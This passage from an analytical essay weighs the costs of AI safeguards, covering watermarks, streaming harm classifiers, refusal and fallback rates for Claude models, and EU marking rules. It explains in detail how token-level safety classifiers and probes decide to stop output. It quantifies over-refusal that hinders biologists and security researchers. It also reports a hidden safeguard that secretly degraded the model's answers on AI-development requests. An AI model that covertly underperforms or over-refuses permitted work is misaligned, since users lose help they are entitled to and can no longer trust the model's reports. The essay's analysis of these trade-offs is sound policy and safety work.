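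In a smaller test, the open-weight model Gemma 7B answered 3,000 everyday questions with and without the watermark. People who compared the answers had no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. The watermark increased generation time by 0.57%, from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds per token.

### What the average can hide

Suppose a watermark causes a fault in 1% of conversations, such as those about drug doses, and raises the thumbs-down rate there by one percentage point. The overall rate then rises by

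0.01 × 1 point = 0.01 points

which is as small as the differences in the Gemini experiment. Even a fault that raised the rate by 20 points in those conversations would move the average by only 0.2 points, half the margin of error in the example above.

Many important subjects make up less than 1% of traffic. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that elections and voting were the subject of about 0.51% of US conversations in the Claude app during one week before the vote. Its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts the share on Election Day at more than 5%. A fault that raised the thumbs-down rate in election conversations by 20 points would have raised the overall rate by about 0.1 points in the earlier week and by more than 1 point on Election Day. The timing of a live experiment can therefore determine whether it detects a fault.

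Breaking the ratings down by subject helps, but it leaves fewer ratings for each subject. If 0.51% of the 200,000 ratings in the example concerned elections, each version would have about 500 of them, and the margin of error would be nearly six points.

Users also can't rate errors they don't notice, and a larger experiment would not solve this. In the laboratory tests, some watermarked medical answers contained invented drug names. A patient asking about a stomach drug may not know its correct name and may well give such an answer a thumbs-up. Ratings of single replies also can't show a loss of variety between replies, an effect of this setting that Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge.

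### How a filter works while text streams

A filter that waited for the complete reply would leave the user looking at an empty screen. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a filter from Anthropic that works during streaming. It is meant to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. One classifier checks the prompt, and another checks the reply as follows:

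1. Claude produces the next token.
2. A smaller language model processes the reply so far and estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful.
3. If the estimate is below a threshold, the token goes to the user and the process repeats.
4. If the estimate is above the threshold, the software stops the stream, and the rest of the reply never appears.

The filter stops a reply if its estimate for any token exceeds the threshold, so longer replies are more likely to trigger a false alarm. If each token had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, the filter would stop 0.5% of harmless replies with 500 tokens and 4.9% of those with 5,000. The real increase is probably smaller, because neighbouring tokens tend to get similar estimates.

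*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that reduces this risk by averaging the scores of neighbouring tokens before converting them into a probability. During training, the average covers 16 tokens. If one token has a score of 6 and the other fifteen have −4, that token alone would give a 99.8% probability of harm. The average score is about −3.4, which gives a probability of 3%.

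Training such a filter is also difficult because each training text has only one label. Suppose two replies open with the same paragraph on household bleach, and only one goes on to dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the estimate of harm for the harmless shared paragraph towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues give most weight to the tokens where the filter's estimate of harm is highest. The filter can then give the opening a low estimate without a penalty, while a high estimate in a harmless text brings a heavy penalty.

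### Refusals per ten million exchanges

Claude refused 0.38 percentage points more of its production traffic with the first version of the filter than without it, equivalent to 38,000 additional refusals per ten million exchanges. This increase was not statistically significant. The sample contained 5,000 conversations, according to Anthropic's announcement of *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), so the difference was only about 19 refusals.

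This doesn't mean the filter may have had no effect on refusals, because a filter can add refusals but can't remove any. If it caused all 19, the true rate of added refusals would probably lie between 0.23% and 0.59%. The filter also required 23.7% more computation, because additional models had to process the text.

The later version first screens exchanges with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that Claude has already computed while writing the reply. If the probe's score is high, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the software combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues evaluated this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, in which a filter processes real traffic without affecting what users receive. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic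 for refusal.

A month of production traffic is a much better basis for estimating a refusal rate of 0.05% than 5,000 conversations, which would contain only two or three refusals. Estimating that rate to within a tenth of its value takes about 770,000 exchanges.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls the change from 0.38% to 0.05% an 87% drop. But Cunningham and colleagues also ran a system of the older design with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. The table compares that system with the newer designs on production traffic.

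| System | Refusal rate | Refusals per ten million | Computation relative to the older design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 0.073% | 7,300 | 100% |
| One classifier for prompt and reply together | 0.038% | 3,800 | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 3,600 | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 0.050% | 5,000 | 3.5% |

By this comparison, refusals fell by about a third, and the final system refused more than the two intermediate ones. Most of the drop from 0.38% therefore seems to come from different thresholds or different traffic. The earlier figure may also count conversations while the later one counts single exchanges, in which case a conversation with five exchanges would have about a 0.25% chance of a refusal under the new system.

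The saving in computation is much clearer. The final system uses 3.5% as much computation as the older design. Since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%, this is consistent with Anthropic's figure of roughly 1%.

It is less clear how many of the 5,000 refusals would be mistakes. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that the system refused, including any dangerous ones. The mistakes are also unlikely to affect all users equally. When the researchers set the probe and the separate classifiers to the same overall refusal rate, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. If one exchange in 500 concerned closely related chemistry or biology, and all the refusals occurred in those exchanges, a quarter of them would end in a refusal while the overall rate stayed at 0.05%.

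### Sending requests to a weaker model

A provider can also send a flagged request to a less capable model. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricted to selected organisations because of its abilities in hacking and biology. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that classifiers look for requests related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (training a rival model on Claude's output). Claude Opus 4.8 answers those requests instead, and the user gets a notice.

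Fallbacks to Opus 4.8 happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers catch harmless requests and that it set them cautiously to release the model sooner. A refusal is usually worse for the user than a fallback, because Opus 4.8 can answer most questions well. With a fallback, the user loses the difference in quality between the two models' answers to that request.

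The difference between the models can be large in the subjects that the classifiers cover. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred molecular biology hypotheses from Mythos models to those from Opus models about 80% of the time. Yet Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

A flagged request can switch the rest of a conversation to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the app keeps using that model until the user changes it back, and the same old message may then trigger another switch. The classifiers also check files, search results and other text that the model processes, so a user can trigger a switch without typing anything about a restricted subject. Anthropic charges some users for requests blocked before any output if the reason is biology, distillation or AI development,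 but not if it is cybersecurity.

At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that took effect without notifying users. mkotlikov's *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* describes it, drawing on the model's system card, the safety document that Anthropic publishes with a model. For certain requests about developing advanced AI, the safeguard would make Fable 5 less effective by changing the prompt, the model's internal activity or a small part of its weights. A user could not have told this from an ordinary failure, and an outside tester would have recorded it as a lack of ability. *Behold Mythos!* (2026) reports that Anthropic soon replaced the safeguard with a refusal or a fallback that the user is told about.

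### The cost for biologists and security researchers

Anthropic's 5% figure is an average over all users. If one session in twenty concerned biology, chemistry or security, and nearly all of those sessions but no others fell back to Opus 4.8, the average would be just under 5%.

Tests by outside companies suggest that fallbacks are concentrated in certain subjects. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fallback on about 8% of its benchmark tasks, mostly on science questions. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* reports many refusals on questions related to biology and security when the company used Anthropic's developer interface. Vals AI therefore let Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 refused, and also calculated scores that count every refusal as a failure. The table gives both scores. The Fable 5 scores come from *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (DeepLearning.AI, 2026), and the scores for its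 successor come from Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

| Model and test | With fallback | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Vals Index (overall score) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 85.02% | 79.03% |

The overall score fell by 0.2 points, but the science score fell by 38. Fable 5 must have refused at least 38% of the science questions, because Opus 4.8 answered that share correctly as the fallback. On the command-line test, 23 of 267 tasks needed a fallback, and the six-point difference means 16 of those 23 succeeded.

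These scores measure how much a user loses without the fallback. Measuring the loss from the fallback itself would require a comparison with the unguarded model on the same tasks, which outside testers could not make because they had no access to Mythos 5.

A change in Fable 5's filter allows a rough estimate of filtering's effect on programming performance. Anthropic suspended the model three days after its launch, following a US government order, and later re-released it with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. Mercor tested the re-released model on its software engineering benchmark, APEX-SWE, and measured 54.8%, about 10 points less than in June. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%. The new classifier flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old one and reduced Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 by about half. Scores on Mercor's tests of other professional work hardly changed.

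In line with these results, Anthropic warns users on its help page to expect high fallback rates even on routine security work, and it doesn't recommend Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic updated the biology classifier in August 2026 and now sends flagged biology requests to the newer Claude Opus 5, which should reduce the loss. The biotechnology software company LatchBio still found frequent refusals when it tested Fable 5.1 on biological data analysis. On one benchmark, the model refused 16.8% of the time with one agent program and 49.3% with another.

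### The product and the developer interface

LatchBio used the same model and benchmark in both cases, so the threefold difference must come from the software around the model. That software determines which instructions and files the model receives, and Anthropic's classifiers check all of them. The refusal rate therefore depends on the whole product, and the same model may have a different rate when tested through another program.

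Tests of Fable 5 through the developer interface tend to overstate the loss for app users. The app switches to Opus automatically, but the developer interface returns a refusal unless the programmer has set up a fallback. App users would get results closer to the 93% on graduate-level science than to the 56%.

A test through the API can also miss measures that exist only in the app, such as its system prompt. The test will understate over-refusal if that prompt makes the model refuse harmless requests more often, and it will understate answer quality if the prompt improves the answers.

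Anthropic raised the second possibility after a study of election answers in October 2026. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) covers seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. On questions about how to vote, 13.9% of the answers were wrong or outdated. That share was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

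McQue's NPR report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), describes the dispute that followed. Anthropic replied that the researchers had done part of their work through the developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit responded that it had compared answers from the interface with answers from the website and found them similar. If so, missing safeguards explain little of Claude's error rate. But the comparison was internal, and "similar" could allow for a difference that matters to voters. Reliably detecting a fall in the error rate from 33% to 25%, for example, would take about 500 answers from each source.

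The researchers also asked some of the questions in Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. Of the Spanish answers about voting, 32% were a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. These figures combine refusals with technical failures, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from safeguards.

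## How developers and regulators weigh the costs

Developers are mostly the ones who decide whether filters, safety prompts and refusal training are worth the loss of capability or calibration. For text watermarks in the European Union, the law has determined part of that decision since August 2026.

### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The marking and detection must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may take into account the type of content, the costs of implementation and the state of the art.

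The obligation has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to systems already on the market since 2 December, after an amendment called the AI Omnibus gave them more time. The law firm Freshfields described this extension as recently agreed in its June commentary, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), and another firm, Faegre Drinker, later reported its formal adoption. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

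The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published on 10 June, turns these general terms into specific commitments. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that its marking is adequate, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*, 82 organisations have signed the part on providers' duties, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

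In July the European Commission (2026) added non-binding guidelines on what the law covers. The table combines the Code and the guidelines.

| Text | Marking required |
|---|---|
| Text in a file, such as a PDF or Word document | Signed metadata and a watermark |
| Free text, such as a chat reply, of more than 200 tokens | Watermark |
| Free text of less than 200 tokens | None |
| Source code, including comments that form part of it | None |
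| An agent's intermediate reasoning | None |
| Translations and corrections of grammar or spelling | None |

Lawyers disagree on some exemptions. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a side-by-side summary of the rules, lists translations as not exempt, but the guidelines include them as an example of what is exempt.

Some of these exclusions cover text that watermarks can damage badly. Code is often low-entropy, and a strong watermark on the hidden reasoning sharply reduced one model's accuracy. But the Commission's reason for the exclusions is that Article 50(2) is meant to protect people from deception, and nobody is deceived by text that only a machine reads. The article fully covers a chat reply about drug doses, even though that reply is also low-entropy in the places that matter.

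### Quality of the mark and quality of the text

The Code's "quality requirements" concern the mark and the detector. Signatories commit to measuring how often the detector errs on texts of varied length and content, and to testing whether the mark survives paraphrasing, translation and deliberate attempts to remove it. The Code does not commit them to checking whether marked answers are as accurate as unmarked ones, or whether repeated answers still vary enough to show the model's uncertainty.

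The requirement that the watermark be imperceptible to people comes closest to protecting users. It rules out garbled text, but it would not rule out the invented drug names in the medical tests by Rieff and colleagues, because many patients would not notice them.

The demand for reliability and robustness could push providers towards stronger watermarks, which do more harm. In the medical tests, raising SynthID's detection rate for Phi-4-14B from 84% to 99% also raised the share of correct answers built on a false premise from about 13.7% to 25.0%. If correct answers are detected at the same rate as all answers, then for every 1,000 correct answers, the stronger setting detects 150 more and adds 113 that are built on a false premise. For a medical service, and perhaps for any service, the extra detection doesn't justify the extra false premises.

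The Code doesn't clearly require 99% detection. Earlier researchers expected regulation to demand that rate, but the final text sets none. It also lets providers restrict access to the text detector because watermarks may be less reliable in free text than in very long text. But signatories promise a high level of reliability as far as it is technically feasible, and 99% evidently is feasible, so a regulator could question the weaker setting.

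The provider could reply that the law takes the costs of implementation into account. But the guidelines' examples of disproportionate cost are closed products, such as a car's navigation system, and technical output that stays inside a company. None of them involves worse answers, so it is unclear whether lost accuracy counts as a cost of implementation.

The Code also doesn't require a separate false positive rate for each language, though signatories must test their detectors on diverse content. A detector could meet an overall target of 1% and still wrongly flag ordinary text far more often in Hindi than in English, as one seems to have done in the eleven-language audit.

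### Anthropic's worldwide watermark

Anthropic signed the Code in July 2026 and now marks Claude's text everywhere. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the mark to one region. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed many models released before the law applied among those marked, some as old as Claude Opus 3. Claude's text is also marked when customers use it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Users can't turn the mark off, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

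Anthropic states that the watermark does not affect the quality of Claude's output, and offers three pieces of evidence. Its internal testing found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but Anthropic gives no figures and doesn't mention benchmark accuracy, calibration or results by language. The other two are Google's live test on Gemini and its comparison by human raters, which both involved Google's models and could not detect errors that readers miss.

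The technical description is also incomplete. Anthropic calls its method a version of SynthID-Text but doesn't say how many candidates compete in each match of the tournament. Only the two-candidate version is distortion-free, and the statement that only the source of randomness changes is consistent with that version. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the software skips repeated contexts or whether replies to the same prompt share a key. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, found the explanation conceptual, with little detail on how the method works.

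A watermark can act on factual choices, contrary to what Anthropic's explanation implies. Anthropic writes that where only one word is right, as in the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, the watermark has nothing to act on. This is true if Claude is nearly certain of the word, but the software has access only to probabilities and has no information about which word is right. If Claude gave a wrong date a probability of 10%, the watermark would treat the right and wrong dates as a choice like any other. A distortion-free watermark would still add no errors on average.

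Outsiders can't easily check the claim about quality because they have no unmarked copy of the newest models. Older models allow partial checks. Someone who saved Claude Opus 4.8's answers before Anthropic added the mark could ask the same questions again and compare, though other changes to the serving software might affect the results. Text from six of the older models may also lack a reliable mark when a developer changes the temperature or similar settings, but those changes also alter the sampling, which complicates the comparison. Anthropic could settle most of the question by publishing benchmark scores with the mark on and off for several keys, as Meta did for TextSeal.

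### Google and OpenAI

Google was using SynthID to mark Gemini's text well before the law required a mark, and it signed the Code on 24 July, according to the trade publication PPC Land. It has also published more about its method than Anthropic has, including the proofs and the live test.

OpenAI has been slower to watermark text. Its July 2026 guidance page for customers, *EU AI Act*, describes signed metadata and SynthID watermarks for images but doesn't mention a text watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's watermarking still focused mainly on images and audio. As a signatory, OpenAI has committed to marking free text of more than 200 tokens.

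Aaronson had worked out a method for watermarking text at OpenAI by 2022, but in 2024 the company was still holding its watermark back. One reason it gave was the effect on people who write English as a second language. They may use a chatbot to improve a text whose ideas are entirely their own. A detector can correctly find the watermark in that text, and a reader may still wrongly conclude that the ideas came from the chatbot.

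Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 essays, of which a chatbot wrote 50 and heavily rewrote another 100 that were students' own work, to improve the English. If the detector catches 90% of both kinds, it flags 135 essays, and 90 of those are by students who did their own thinking. A lower false positive rate would not reduce that number, because none of these flags is a technical error. Anthropic acknowledges that its mark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

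The EU rules partly solve this problem. They exempt grammar correction but not rewrites that change the style. They also let providers limit the text detector to regulators, journalists, researchers, schools and similar users. Anthropic currently offers its detector only to such groups and to some companies. These limits keep the detector away from suspicious employers, but not from schools and universities, where false accusations of cheating are most likely.

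### What developers publish about the costs

Developers usually publish a system card or technical report with a major model. These documents and related papers include measurements of the drawbacks of safeguards, but often only as a single average. For example, Anthropic reports a refusal rate for its newer weapons filter but doesn't break it down by subject or language.

Anthropic reported an average fallback rate for Claude Fable 5, but it was an outside company, Vals AI, that showed how much larger the effect was on science questions. Anthropic has the model without its safeguards, so it could measure how much the filters lower Fable 5's score on any benchmark.

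OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 included calibration plots. But none of the nine recent reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed gives a calibration score, so a customer can't tell whether the developers measured calibration.

A system card can also disclose a cost that is hidden in the product. Fable 5's card did this for a hidden safeguard on AI development, which Anthropic soon replaced.

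### Three ways to strike the balance

One approach is to try to refuse less while keeping the same level of safety, as with Anthropic's newer weapons filter and OpenAI's safe-completion training. Such improvements are hard to object to, but they have limits. Once a filter is as accurate as its developer can make it, blocking fewer harmless requests means letting more harmful ones through.

A second approach accepts many false alarms in a few dangerous subjects, as Fable 5 does with its cautious classifiers. This allowed Anthropic to release the model sooner, and people who work on other subjects get nearly all of its benefit. The false alarms hinder biologists, chemists and security researchers, including those who work on defences against the threats the classifiers are meant to stop.

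Microsoft's September 2026 draft code of conduct takes a third approach and ranks human control above finishing the task, whatever the subject of the request. For example, an agent moving a company's files overnight might find that the last folder needs a permission nobody has granted. Under this ranking it should stop, even if it could find a way in, and the staff would find the job unfinished in the morning. A benchmark that scores only finished jobs would count this as a lack of ability.

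Taken literally, a ranking of control above finished tasks means that no number of finished tasks makes up for one loss of control. The developer then doesn't have to estimate probabilities that nobody knows. But nearly every action an agent takes carries some small risk of exceeding what its user wanted, and an agent that stopped for every such risk would be useless. The developer therefore still has to weigh the two when choosing how large a risk justifies stopping.

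### False alarms against harms avoided

For a filter against catastrophic misuse, the weighing can be a short calculation. The filter is worthwhile if

false alarms × cost of each < reduction in the risk of disaster × damage from a disaster

The table applies this to ten million uses of a model. The two alarm rates, 0.05% for the weapons filter and 5% for Fable 5's fallbacks, come from Anthropic and are used here as if every alarm were false. The other numbers, including the $10 billion in damage from a disaster, are invented for illustration.

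| | Narrow filter that refuses | Broad filter with a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| Cost of each | $10 | $2 |
| Total cost | $50,000 | $1 million |
| Smallest worthwhile reduction in risk | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

On these assumptions, the narrow filter is worth using if it prevents one disaster in every 200,000 batches of ten million uses. It could be worth using even if only 9 of its 5,000 refusals, or about one in 550, stopped someone dangerous and the rest were mistaken.

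The result is different for minor harms. If the same filter targeted insulting jokes that each do $100 of damage, and again stopped nine, it would prevent $900 of harm at a cost of $50,000. Strict filters are therefore much easier to defend for biological weapons than for insulting jokes, even if they are equally accurate for both.

The weakest part of the calculation is the reduction in risk, which nobody can measure directly because it depends on what dangerous users do after a refusal. If nine in ten of them would get the same help from another model or a textbook, the filter prevents only a tenth of the harm one would estimate by counting blocked requests. People can therefore assume a tiny reduction if they distrust the filter, or a large one if they fear a pandemic. The calculation can't settle their disagreement, but it can help them identify the assumption behind it.

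A broad filter can also cause rare, large losses. An average cost of $2 per fallback is plausible if most fallbacks lead to a slightly worse answer. But if one in 10,000 delays important research and costs $1 million, those 50 cases add $50 million to the filter's cost, and the smallest worthwhile reduction in risk rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200. A developer that counts refusals without checking who received them would miss these losses.

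### Whether users should bear the costs

The main argument for accepting some loss of capability and calibration is that these measures mostly benefit people other than the user. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter gains nothing from a watermark in it, and a biologist gains little from a filter that blocks their own harmless question. If users could switch these measures off, many would, including the few the measures are meant to stop. If a rule requires every provider to watermark its text, none loses customers by doing so. The losses can also be small. A well-chosen watermark adds no errors on average, and the best tests of such watermarks found little or no loss of accuracy.

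The objection is that users often don't know they are getting worse answers. If they see a notice that a weaker model has answered, they can rephrase the question, check the answer more carefully or go elsewhere. Without one, they won't know to do any of this or to complain, so the developer never learns of the loss. Anthropic published its watermarking plans, but it did so through a help-centre update, as Barnes & Thornburg point out, and the text itself carries no visible label. 404 Media reports considerable anger among users.

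Publishing a watermark's settings, and results from paired tests with and without it, would be more useful than putting a notice on every watermarked reply. Journalists, researchers and business customers could examine that information on everyone's behalf. Readers couldn't tell from a notice which words the watermark had changed or whether the changes made the reply worse. The law already requires providers to make the watermark detectable, and it could also require them to report how it affects accuracy.

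The complaint that some users lose more than others is harder to answer. Speakers of Arabic or Turkish may lose more from a watermark than English speakers, and a few professions account for many of the filters' false alarms. A low average doesn't reduce the losses of these groups. People outside the EU also receive Claude's watermark, though they could not vote for the lawmakers who required it.
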